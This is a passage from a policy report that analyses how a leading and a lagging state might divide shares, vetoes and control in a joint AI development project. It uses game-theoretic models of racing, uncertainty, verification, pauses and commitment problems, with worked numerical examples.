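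Vetoes are harder to adjust. Forethought's proposal requires a two-thirds majority, plus the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, for decisions such as what goals to give the models and when to deploy them. Every founder's leadership would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Two thirds means six of the nine founders, so each has real but limited influence. With only two states, any voting rule either lets one of them act alone or requires both to agree, so the laggard has a full veto or none.

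The two states could still limit what the veto covers. Forethought says of its plan that most of the benefit of an international project comes from giving other countries influence over a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. Aarne and Petrie describe a broad veto, which would let each bloc disable much of the other's computing power, and a narrow one, which would cover only new kinds of training runs or much larger deployments. They don't expect states to use a veto often. It is meant to give the laggard leverage to make the leader slow down or share.

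The harm a veto can do also depends on what happens when someone uses it. Aarne and Petrie propose using devices on AI chips to enforce agreed rules. If the states failed to renew the rules, the devices could fall back on a basic set of permissions that allowed ordinary uses but stopped frontier research. This would make a veto easier for the leader to concede, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

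Control over the final system is the hardest term to divide, because the decision about whose instructions the system follows could matter more than everything else in the treaty. Suppose control makes up half of the project's value in the worked example, and the laggard insists on an equal say. If an equal say is worth half of the control, the laggard's stake can't go below 25%, even if it gives up all of the profits. The zone closes once the leader's odds pass about 87%. If control is 80% of the value, the smallest stake is 40% and the zone closes at 69%. If control is only a quarter of the value, the zone never closes, because the laggard can give up enough of the remaining value in exchange for its equal say.

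### Paying to make up the difference

In theory, side payments can therefore fix many of these deals. Under equal terms or a minimum stake, the laggard has to compensate the leader, perhaps with cheaper electricity, market access or concessions in an unrelated dispute. The leader has to compensate the laggard under a pause.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the gap is 0.1, a catastrophe cost of 1.5 prizes is too low to keep the laggard to the pause. Pausing is worth 0.27 to the laggard, while racing as the leader pauses is worth 0.39. A payment worth 0.12 of the prize would make up the difference. The leader gains 0.33 when a mutual pause replaces a mutual race, so it could make this payment and still be much better off than in the race.

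As in Stafford and Trager's model, a lump sum wouldn't hold the laggard to its promise, so the leader would have to pay only while the pause lasted and would need some way to check that it was holding. If the prize is lasting dominance over the other state, 12% of it is probably more than a government could pay in cash. Most of the payment would have to be a promise to share what the final system produces, and the laggard could collect on it only after the leader had won.

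## Uncertainty about who is ahead: when it helps a deal and when it prevents one

This report has so far assumed that the two states agree on the leader's odds of winning. In practice, governments have to estimate those odds, and the effect on a deal depends on whether their estimates match. Uncertainty can help when both states are equally unsure who will win, because each may be better off with a guaranteed share than with a gamble. But if each state is optimistic about its own chances, there may be no split that both would accept.

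### A sure share against a gamble

If two evenly matched states race and nothing goes wrong, each has a 50% chance of winning the whole prize. In the worked example, we treated that chance as worth the same as a guaranteed half, because we assumed that the second half of the prize is worth as much as the first. But if half of the prize would already make a country rich and secure, the second half is worth less to it.

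A simple way to represent this is to value a share s at its square root. The whole prize is then worth 1, half is worth 0.71 and a quarter is worth 0.5. The fallbacks stay the same, because a race still ends in everything or nothing. With the race risk at 0.20, the project risk at 0.05 and no joining cost, the leader accepts a share s if

0.95 × √s ≥ 0.8p

and the laggard accepts it if

0.95 × √(1 − s) ≥ 0.8(1 − p).

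At even odds the race is worth 0.40 to each state, so √s must be at least 0.42 and s at least 18%.

| Leader's odds of winning (p) | Leader's smallest share | Largest share the laggard concedes | Width | Width if racing were no riskier than the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18% | 82% | 64.5 points | 50 points |
| 0.80 | 45% | 97% | 51.8 points | 32 points |
| 0.95 | 64% | 99.8% | 35.8 points | 9.5 points |

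If each part of the prize had the same value, the zone would be 15.8 points wide in every row. Caution makes it much wider, especially at even odds, when the states know least about who would win. The last column excludes the safety gain and shows only what the states gain by avoiding the gamble on who wins. That gain is 2p(1 − p), which falls to zero when the leader is certain to win.

Caution can also make a deal possible again. When the race risk fell to 0.06 at 95% odds, no share suited both states. With square-root values, and with the joining cost included again, any leader's share between 92.4% and 99.5% would suit both.

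### Whether states value AI this way

Aarne and Petrie use a compromise figure in which winning outright is worth 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement. This implies about the same caution as assuming that value rises with the square root of the share, which makes winning outright worth 1.41 times as much as getting half. But both figures are assumptions, and some governments talk as though only first place counts.

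*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over how to divide a prize. They note that the winner may gain prestige, and that the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966 to win the space race.

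If each state values a share at its square, half of the prize is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. At even odds, each state then needs 65% of the project, so no division satisfies both. This remains true until the leader's odds pass about 99%, when the laggard has almost no chance of winning. Such states would do better to build the project safely and then draw lots for the whole prize. At 80% odds, both would prefer a draw that gave the leader between a 67% and an 83% chance, but the loser would have to honour the result.

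The value of a larger share may differ between parts of the same project. Additional electricity, medicine and profit are probably worth less to a country the more it already has. Control of the final system may not follow this pattern, since a state with 40% of the votes can be outvoted every time. If so, a guaranteed share is most attractive in a treaty that divides the output and gives neither state control, and least attractive to a government that wants the output mainly for the control it brings.

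### The veil of ignorance

Philosophers have long argued for settling terms before anyone knows who will gain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi had similarly imagined a person with an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that this person would choose whatever made average wellbeing highest. Rawls thought people behind the veil would first protect whoever ended up worst off.

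Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments both lead to an equal split between the two states if the value of a share grows with its square root. If value is instead proportional to the share, Harsanyi's chooser has no preference, because every split adds up to the same total, while Rawls's chooser still prefers an equal split.

The AI Safety Book's *Other Cooperation Mechanisms* lists the veil as one way to align each party's stake with the common interest. It warns that the same mechanisms could help AI developers collude.

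Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his discussion of collaboration, he thinks it is good to start early, while nobody knows who will benefit more, but the project doesn't yet look important then. He suggests that for now it may be enough to promote a "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. This principle is easy to endorse, but it doesn't specify each state's share, so neither state could use it to hold the other to anything.

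Rawls's choosers know nothing about themselves, whereas the leader knows that it is ahead. With an 80% chance of winning, it will not accept the terms it would have accepted at 50%. It also can't unlearn that it is ahead, so it matters whether the states sign before or after they find out. Suppose two states seem level, and a test next month will show that one of them has a 95% chance of winning, with each equally likely to be that one. If they sign now for half each, the deal is worth 0.67 to each of them, using square-root values and no penalty for joining. If they wait and then settle in the middle of the range both would accept, at 82% to 18%, each can expect only 0.63. Waiting lowers the expected value by about 6%, though both figures are well above the 0.40 they would expect from racing.

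Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a more abrupt change. In its scenario without early deals, nobody can insure their wealth against what happens after AGI, and once one major power pulls ahead it is too late to negotiate. In the worked example, a deal is still possible when the leader has 95% odds of winning and the race is still dangerous, but not once the leader is sure of winning safely, because it then has nothing left to insure.

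### When both states expect to win

Conflicting optimism does its damage by raising the sum of the fallbacks. Let e be the amount by which the two estimates exceed 100%. In the original worked example, with the joining cost included and no extra caution,

width = (0.11 − 0.8e) / 0.95.

No deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 114% (e ≈ 0.14). If the leader puts its chance at 80% and the laggard puts its own at 30%, the leader needs a share of at least 69.5% and the laggard will concede up to 72.6%, so they can agree. If the laggard's estimate rises to 35%, it will concede only 68.4%, which is less than the leader needs.

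The more dangerous the race, the more two rivals can disagree about who is ahead and still reach a deal. At a race risk of 0.30, their estimates of their own chances of winning could add up to 130% and some share would still suit both. At 0.12, they could add up to only about 103%. A leader that has made its own race safer therefore leaves less room for honest mistakes about who is ahead. Risk aversion leaves considerably more room. With square-root values and no joining cost, two evenly matched states could each believe they had an 83% chance of winning and still find a share that suited both.

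Both governments can reach such estimates without being vain. Suppose the leader is really eight months ahead, and both states keep their best systems internal for four months before release. If each compares its own internal systems with its rival's released ones, the leader thinks it is twelve months ahead and the laggard thinks it is four months behind. Under Gan's rule that each month multiplies the odds by about 1.08, the leader puts its chance at 72% and the laggard puts its own at 42%. These add up to 114%, just enough to close the bargaining zone. A careful analyst would allow for the rival's hidden systems, but would have to guess how far ahead of the released ones they were.

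### Why a state might hide its position or exaggerate it

A laggard, like a leader, can get better terms by exaggerating its chances. If the laggard in the worked example persuades the leader that it has a 35% chance when it really has 20%, the leader's smallest acceptable share falls from 69.5% to 56.8%. Secrecy can also improve a side's terms. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite Meirowitz and Sartori, who argue that states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely.

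A state may also want to influence how hard its rival races. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the contest and accept Soviet demands. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 they had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

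South Africa chose secrecy over speed in building its nuclear weapons. It assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa because it refused inspections, but no rival began an arms race in response.

If an AI leader hides its best systems to avoid alarming the laggard, it can't point to them when it asks for 80% of a joint project. If it shows them, the laggard may race harder or copy what it sees.

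### What happens when capabilities become public

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model how information changes the danger of a race. They keep the trade-off between speed and safety from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but a higher score improves a state's chances of winning without guaranteeing it. The decisiveness of the race, m, sets how much a higher score helps. If dropping every precaution raises a state's score by 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 57% chance of winning when m is 3 and a 65% chance when m is 6.

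When both states know each other's capabilities, and losing is as bad as a disaster, the model's equations reduce to a short rule:

a state's safety level = 1 / (m × its rival's chance of winning), up to a maximum of 1.

A state can be careful when its rival is unlikely to win. This rule gives a race risk for each level of the leader's odds, so the risk no longer has to be guessed. The table uses these risks in the worked example, with j at 0.05 and K at 0.04.

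| Leader's odds of winning | Race risk, m = 3 | Width of the zone, m = 3 | Race risk, m = 6 | Width of the zone, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 25.6 points | 0.67 | 60.7 points |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 2.8 points | 0.29 | 21.2 points |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | no zone | 0.04 | no zone |

Proof that two states are evenly matched widens the range of deals both would accept, while proof of a large gap narrows that range or eliminates it. When m is 6, no such deal exists once the leader's odds pass about 89%.

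As in the earlier model, a race in which states know no one's capabilities, not even their own, is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own. A state that knows its own capability is low cuts corners on safety in the hope of catching up.

Whether public or private information is safer depends on m, which measures how far an advantage, rather than luck, decides the race. In the case the paper illustrates, public information is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When the race depends largely on luck, cutting corners gains little even for close rivals, and public information stops weak laggards from taking desperate risks. Even the smallest advantage matters in a decisive race, and the result is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues found.

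Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think races tend to become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when a bomb would be ready. If they are right, two AI powers should compare capabilities early, because disclosure late in a close race makes a deal more valuable and failure to reach one more damaging.

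The historical support for this is thin. The paper's four cases are the missile race, the space race, South Africa's bomb and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They fit the pattern, but they were chosen to illustrate the argument, and they differed in many other ways.

### Why slow news makes restraint harder

A joint project requires its members to stop racing outside it and to believe that the others have stopped. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine this problem for two firms, and both suggest that the results might apply to rival states.

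In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whether equally capable firms race depends on the danger, summed up in a single rate called the effective hazard. Firms race if this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and endless racing is unstable if it is above (1 − g)α. In between, firms can keep racing or can keep to restraint, advancing only as fast as safety research does. Here α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β is how fast they shrink with its rival's, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed.

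With the paper's illustrative values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms each get 0.40 if both hold back and 0.345 if both race. But a firm slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would do better if they held back.

In this version, the firms can see each other's capabilities immediately. If internal systems instead stay hidden for a time L before release, a firm can speed up unnoticed, build a lead of (1 − g)L and keep it after the rival responds. In the middle range, restraint then holds only if L is short enough. Above that range it can hold with any lag, and below it restraint can't hold at all. For a constant hazard and the same illustrative values, the paper's formula allows a lag of 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9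 but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but restraint in the less dangerous race requires a lag about seven times shorter.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops racing cannot restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped after a random delay. If the rival learns immediately, both firms stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and stop too. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster can be stable, because a firm that stops falls behind and the danger continues until its rival finds out.

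Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is intermediate, they might do that or might stop at once. When it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate trust, moderately faster news can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first, which eliminates the outcome in which both stop at once. Only a further improvement restores it. For two states, this is an argument against improving monitoring only moderately, although the model assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and a state might be able to.

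### Terms that depend on a later measurement

States that disagree about the odds can sign a deal without first settling the disagreement, by agreeing that their shares will depend on the result of a later measurement. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why this can be better for both sides.

In their example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If they split it, each gets 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Neither cares about the colour, but both expect to do better by betting on it. They both prefer the bet only if each is more than two thirds sure of their colour, so mild disagreement isn't enough.

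Suppose a system, such as a company or a shared AI, acts for several parties, and no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. The system must then judge its actions for each party by that party's own beliefs. Over time, it must also give more priority to whoever better predicted what it observes, in proportion to how much better. If the parties share the same beliefs, even if they are unsure who is ahead, the priorities stay fixed, by a theorem of Harsanyi's. If each party thinks it is ahead, the deal needs to include some kind of bet.

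In the worked example, suppose the leader puts its chance of winning the race at 80% and the laggard puts its own at 40%. The leader needs at least 69.5% of the joint project and the laggard will concede at most 64.2%, so no fixed share works. Now suppose they agree to measure who is ahead, and to give the leader 85% if the measurement puts it ahead and 25% if it doesn't. If each thinks it is as likely to come out ahead in the measurement as to win the race, the leader expects 73% on average and the laggard expects 39%, which is more than the 35.8% it needs. Both would therefore sign, although at least one of them must be wrong, because their expectations add up to 112%.

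States that value every part of the prize equally would bet all of it on the measurement of who is ahead, while more cautious states would bet less. If two states start with equal priority and value a share of the prize by its square root, their best bet gives the leader 64% when the measurement favours it and 20% when it doesn't.

Such terms also make bluffing less useful. Suppose a leader with true odds of 80% claims 95% and asks for 88% of the project. The laggard can instead offer 93% if the measurement puts the leader ahead and nothing otherwise. This offer is worth 88% on average to a leader whose odds really are 95%, but 74% to the one that is bluffing, which is slightly less than the 75% it would have received from an equal division of the gain if it had told the truth.

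Basing each state's share on a later measurement of capability has a serious weakness. If a better result next year brings a larger share, both states have a reason to race until then, which the project was meant to prevent. They could instead measure where each stood on the day they signed, using sealed copies of their systems. This would remove that reason to race, but each state would have to trust that the other had sealed its best work.

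Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. Rivals that hide their systems don't meet this condition, and a laggard that sees the leader bet heavily might reasonably conclude that the leader knows something it doesn't. The state that loses the bet when the lead is measured will have the most reason to leave, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

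### Who would do the measuring

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests using outside experts, such as the evaluation organisation METR, as embedded evaluators who track a developer's internal research. Their reports would let rivals learn about internal systems sooner, and a firm might gain by committing to such reports in advance.

Two governments would have to negotiate the choice of evaluator as part of the deal. Beijing is unlikely to let an American organisation decide how large China's share should be, and Washington would object to a Chinese one. A joint team would need access to both states' best systems, so each state would be showing its rival's experts the secrets that account for much of what it would lose by joining. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two, which gives some idea of what such access can be worth.

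If a treaty sets a state's share at 85% or 25% depending only on which state is ahead, the evaluators could announce who leads and keep the details sealed. This would also avoid some of the danger of publishing a close result late in a decisive race, particularly if both states had signed and stopped racing before anyone unsealed the details.

Critch and Russell's result suggests that the shared AI system could instead settle the bets itself, based on what it observes. The states would then not need an outside referee, but they would have to trust the system's observations and its handling of the terms. Two governments would almost certainly insist on keeping some control over the system after building it, a case the paper leaves for later work.

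## Waiting for a bigger lead, and keeping a deal when the gap moves

A state that is only slightly ahead might prefer to race for another year and negotiate from a stronger position, because waiting could get it a much larger share of the project. In the worked example, dividing the gain equally gives a state 50% of the project at even odds and 75% once its odds reach 80%.

### Why waiting gains nothing on average

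An honest forecast of who will win already accounts for everything the forecaster expects to happen next year. If a state puts its chance of winning at 50% and thinks that chance may rise to 80%, it must also think it may fall below 50%. The possible future values, weighted by how likely they are, must average 50%, because otherwise today's forecast should have been different.

Suppose the state's chance of winning the race will be either 80% or 20% in a year, with equal probability. Its share will then be 75% or 25%, which averages out to the 50% it could get now. But waiting exposes it to a year of race risk. If that risk is 4%, roughly a fifth of the 20% for the whole race, signing now is worth 0.455 to each state and waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.455, or about 0.437. The difference is a third of what each would gain from the deal.

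The same holds for a state well ahead. Suppose a leader at 80% has three chances in four of reaching 95% next year. If the 80% already reflects those odds, the leader must fall to 35% in the remaining case. Its share would be 88% if it rose and 37% if it fell, which again averages the 75% it could have today. Waiting may be tempting because it would improve the leader's terms three times out of four.

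McGuire advises stretching the American lead before negotiating, but waiting helps only if Beijing doubts that tighter export controls will work and would have to see the results before conceding more. If both governments expect the controls to work, today's odds already reflect the longer lead, and Washington can ask for the better terms now.

### When waiting can pay

A leader may know that it is stronger than the laggard believes. Suppose an unreleased system gives it a 95% chance of winning, but the laggard thinks the chance is 80%. The laggard will concede at most 81% of the project, which is worth 0.75 to the leader, less than the 0.76 it would get from racing. If the leader's strength becomes public next year, it can expect 88% of the project, worth 0.78 even after the year's 4% risk, so it waits. A laggard that understands this should take a delay as a sign of hidden strength, but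 a weaker leader could delay to give the same impression, and the 4% risk is probably too small to deter it.

Waiting also lets the states choose not to sign at all, which is valuable if the gain from pooling may vanish. Suppose two level states know that within a year one of them will be in the position that closed the zone earlier. The leader would then have 95% odds of winning, and the race would be worth 0.94 to the two together, against 0.91 for the project. Counting the year's 4% risk, waiting is worth about 0.90 to them today, so signing now is still slightly better. If the year's risk were below about 3%, both states would do better to wait, even though the one that fell behind would then have nothing to offer the leader in return for a share of the project.

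Finally, a government may discount the danger. If it counts only a quarter of the year's risk, it will put the loss from waiting at about 0.005, compared with 0.02 for its half of the joining cost. Much of that 0.02 is political trouble that comes at signing. If delay would leave the trouble to the next government, waiting looks attractive to the people who decide, regardless of its effect on the country's prospects.

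States that dislike gambles have a further reason to sign early, as the square-root example showed, but states that care only about coming first have a reason to wait.

### Whether leads grow or close

A government that waits is usually betting that its lead will grow. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower whose gaps in AI quality, use and hardware affect one another. Better AI spreads more widely through the economy, wide use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more chips. But knowledge also spreads to the follower, and the gaps tend to close. Sytsma calls it a "decisive economic advantage" when the reinforcing effects outweigh the opposing ones and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

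Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each shrink by about 20% a year if left alone, which halves them in three and a half years. When chips are plentiful, the model's condition for the lead to grow anyway is

(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > 0.2 × 0.2.

Two effects of just over 0.2 each are enough. Sytsma lets both range from 0 to 1, because nobody has measured either.

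Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. These are the results when investment responds quickly to higher productivity:

| Length of the head start | Gap closes | Gap tends to grow, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
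| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

Leads compound in about four runs out of five. A longer head start makes the final gap bigger but hardly changes how often the gap closes, which depends on the strength of the feedbacks. When investment responds slowly, the gap still closes in only 20% to 24% of runs.

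The one-in-five figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Sytsma uses a uniform distribution from −0.30 to 0.50 for the rate at which a quality lead reinforces itself, so the rate starts out positive in more than three fifths of the runs. Those runs account for 96% of the cases in which the income gap reaches 100-fold. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and never escapes control, and it treats the prize as national income rather than a single decisive system.

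Even so, the result shows why the length of a lead is a poor guide to the odds. Two governments could agree that the gap is eight months and still disagree sharply about p, because one thinks leads compound and the other thinks they close. If leads compound, the laggard also loses most of its ability to resist. Sytsma simulates measures that slow the leader's progress and expansion once its income is five times the follower's. The strongest version prevents a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where the technology doesn't improve itself, but in only 12% of the cases where it does.

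Efforts to widen the lead may give the leader only a little more time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises this to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which knowledge spreads from the leader raises it to 14.9.

### Why a state cannot bind its future self

The case against waiting assumes that an early deal will hold after one state pulls ahead. Suppose two evenly matched states agree to take half each, and a year later one of them would have an 80% chance of winning a race outside the project. Racing is then worth 0.64 to that state and half the project only 0.455, so it will demand new terms. If the two settle on 75% and 25%, neither has lost on average, and they have still avoided a year of racing. Renegotiation does little harm to states that care only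 about average outcomes, as long as luck decides which of them gains.

A deal is harder to keep when joining the project itself changes the odds and both states can see this coming. Fearon used this commitment problem to explain preventive war, and *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) finds it behind coups and civil wars too, even when each side knows everything about the other. The side that will be stronger later can hand over everything there is to divide today, but its rival can't rely on getting much after that. If the rival can secure more than this by acting now, it will act.

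In one of the models Powell discusses, a poor majority governs and the rich can stage a coup during an economic crisis. The majority would gladly keep taxes low for years to prevent one, but once the economy recovers and the threat disappears, it will want to raise them again. The rich know this, and low taxes in the crisis year alone are not enough to satisfy them, so they stage a coup while they can.

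Powell's general condition is that bargaining must fail if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which in a joint AI project is the gain from pooling. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) applies this to a declining state facing a rising one. If war would destroy a fifth of the value of the disputed territory, and both states are patient, the declining state attacks once it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. The condition also covers concessions that strengthen the other side, such as territory with military value. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

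Know-how is a concession of this kind. In the worked example, the surplus is 0.11 and each percentage point in the chance of winning is worth 0.008, so a predictable shift of about 14 points uses up the surplus. Almost all the value of a decisive system comes at the end, so there is little to hand over in the meantime.

Suppose the leader has 80% odds, and working inside the project would raise the laggard's chance in a renewed race from 20% to 35%. The laggard could then demand 0.28, leaving the leader at most 0.63 of the project's 0.91. Racing now is worth 0.64 to the leader, so it doesn't join. The laggard would like to promise to accept less, but it could still leave once its odds had improved.

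The leader has the same trouble making credible promises. If the laggard moves its chips and engineers into a programme on the leader's territory, the leader's odds in a renewed race might rise from 80% to 95%. The leader could then hold out for 0.76, leaving the laggard at most 0.15, less than its fallback of 0.16 before joining. Britain suffered something like this in 1946, when the United States cut off the nuclear cooperation that the two countries' leaders had agreed to continue after the war.

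These calculations assume that a member stops bearing its part of the joining cost when it leaves, and that the race it returns to is as dangerous as before. If so, the state that most needs protection changes with the gap. A leader at 95% can gain only five more points, so the laggard has little to fear if the leader grows stronger, while the leader could lose much more if the laggard catches up. Near parity, either could pull ahead. If a long lead also makes racing safer, a leader far ahead has more reason to leave, and the laggard needs protection again.

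Retaliation is a weak remedy for a state far behind. Powell describes a model by de Figueiredo in which two political parties can each leave the other's policies alone or overturn them on taking office. If each party values having both sets of policies in force 80% as much as having only its own, mutual restraint is better for both than constant overturning only when neither governs more than 80% of the time. A party that almost never governs can't retaliate against a breach. Neither can a laggard that will almost never be ahead, and its only threat may be to race recklessly.

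### How long a pause can hold

A deal can also fail while the visible gap stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a 36-month pause during which both states stop improving their AI and continue safety research. Computing power still doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. A follower that would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheated from the start would need 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two.

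Those 12 months are twice the follower's lag because 81% of its progress at the start comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That flow fades as the gap closes, leaving the follower with only its own slow research. A follower that relies less on the leader catches up faster.

In Gan's payoffs, a state gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 if its rival catches it cheating and both go back to racing. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. The less time there is to catch a cheating state, the more monitoring this takes. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by about 0.86 at first and by 1.8 by month 24, but each gains only 1.5 from the pause. The loss exceeds the gain after month 18.9, and from then on at least one state would rather race than accept the monitoring.

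Gan also asks what happens when the two states are more alike. All the followers below are six months behind.

| Follower's progress that comes from the leader | Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| none | 71% | 6.0 | never |
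| none | 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 | never |

Deterring a follower that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least start an agreement.

If the states are equal in capability as well, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. No agreement holds if a six-month lead is enough, but cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the lead must be 12 months.

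A bigger lead gives the leader longer to respond, because the follower has further to go. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but gets no help from the leader's discoveries, it has to be at least 11.6 months behind for an agreement to start. But if the leader would win more of the control in a race, the follower has less to gain from the pause. When the leader would get 60% of the control instead of half, cooperation ends in month 2.9. Gan varies the lag and the share separately, so the model doesn't show which effect is stronger.

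The dates depend heavily on the chosen inputs. The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and the 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. The main example fixes the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks as computing power grows, the date moves from month 18.9 to as early as month 12.4. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme moves it to month 10.9.

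Two other assumptions matter more for the argument. Gan counts the leader as losing if it is overtaken during the pause, although in the calibration the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. Deterrence is weak, since a state that cheats at the minimum level of monitoring has a 68% chance of getting away with it.

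A race can be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart isn't credible. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so cooperation can't begin at the start. It becomes possible in month 6.1, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and ends in month 10.4.

Unlike a pause, a joint project would keep advancing its own frontier, so a secret programme would have to catch up with a moving frontier. But the project's members would also learn from one another and become more alike. A partner that left with the project's know-how would be more like the followers at the bottom of the table than the one at the top.

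Some terms make cooperation last longer. If both states commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the pause becomes safer and more worth keeping, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The states could also require faster detection as the pause goes on, because an alarm that takes ten months is fast enough at the start but too slow at month 12.

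### Terms that change with the gap

**Staged transfers** mainly protect the leader, which hands over know-how in steps and stops if the laggard breaks its word. But steps alone don't increase how much the leader can give and still prefer sharing to racing. Suppose the plan is to raise the laggard's odds outside the project by 30 points in three equal steps. At the end the laggard could hold out for 0.40, leaving the leader at most 0.51. After the first step, racing would still be worth 0.56 to the leader, so it would break off the deal.

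The leader would accept the whole plan at the start only if it received something worth about 0.13 of the prize along the way, perhaps a larger share of the profits from early systems. The project could also hold back the most useful knowledge until the decisive system is nearly finished, when a partner that left would have little time to use it. The laggard would then need protection too, because if it closed its programme on the first day and received the technology in the third year, it would have no programme to return to if the deal failed in between. It could instead close its programme in stages, as it receives the technology.

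**Recalculating the shares on a schedule** gives the state that has grown stronger less reason to leave the deal, but it reduces the weaker state's share. The share doesn't have to change every time the odds do. If it starts at the midpoint of the zone, both states will still accept it as long as the leader's odds move by less than about 7 points either way. When the odds move further, the treaty could move the share only to the nearest edge of the new zone. If the leader's odds rose from 80% to 95%, its share would then go from 75% to 82% instead of 88%, and the laggard would keep 18% instead of 12%.

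This works for shifts that come from luck or from outside the project. It doesn't help a leader that fears its rival will learn from the project, because the treaty would then reward the laggard for catching up. It also gives each state a reason to build up its private strength before every review, as shares tied to a later measurement do. Once the two states have merged their programmes, they are no longer racing, so the odds at a review are a guess about who would win if they were.

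**Placing assets under joint control** stops each side's fallback from improving in the first place. In the worked example, the 80% leader must not be able to walk out with odds above about 94%, nor the laggard with odds above about 34%. The founders could split the keys to the model, as in Forethought's plan, or put the computers where neither side can seize them all.

Dividing the chips gives limited protection against a state leaving the project. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a state that seizes half the project's chips still works at about 71% of full speed. Split keys protect the deal better, because without them the departing state loses the model.

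Joint ownership protects the laggard better than the leader. Chips and model files can be kept behind two locks, but an engineer who has learned how the system works keeps that knowledge after going home. A leader would therefore want to teach in stages, even if both sides own the hardware and models. The laggard has the most reason to insist on locks that are hard to undo. In de Figueiredo's model, the party that rarely governs accepts a costly and rigid version of its policy to keep its rival from overturning it. A state that expects to fall further behind might likewise accept a slower, clumsier project that the leader can't dissolve.

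## Past cases in which the gap changed: the atomic bomb and satellite communications

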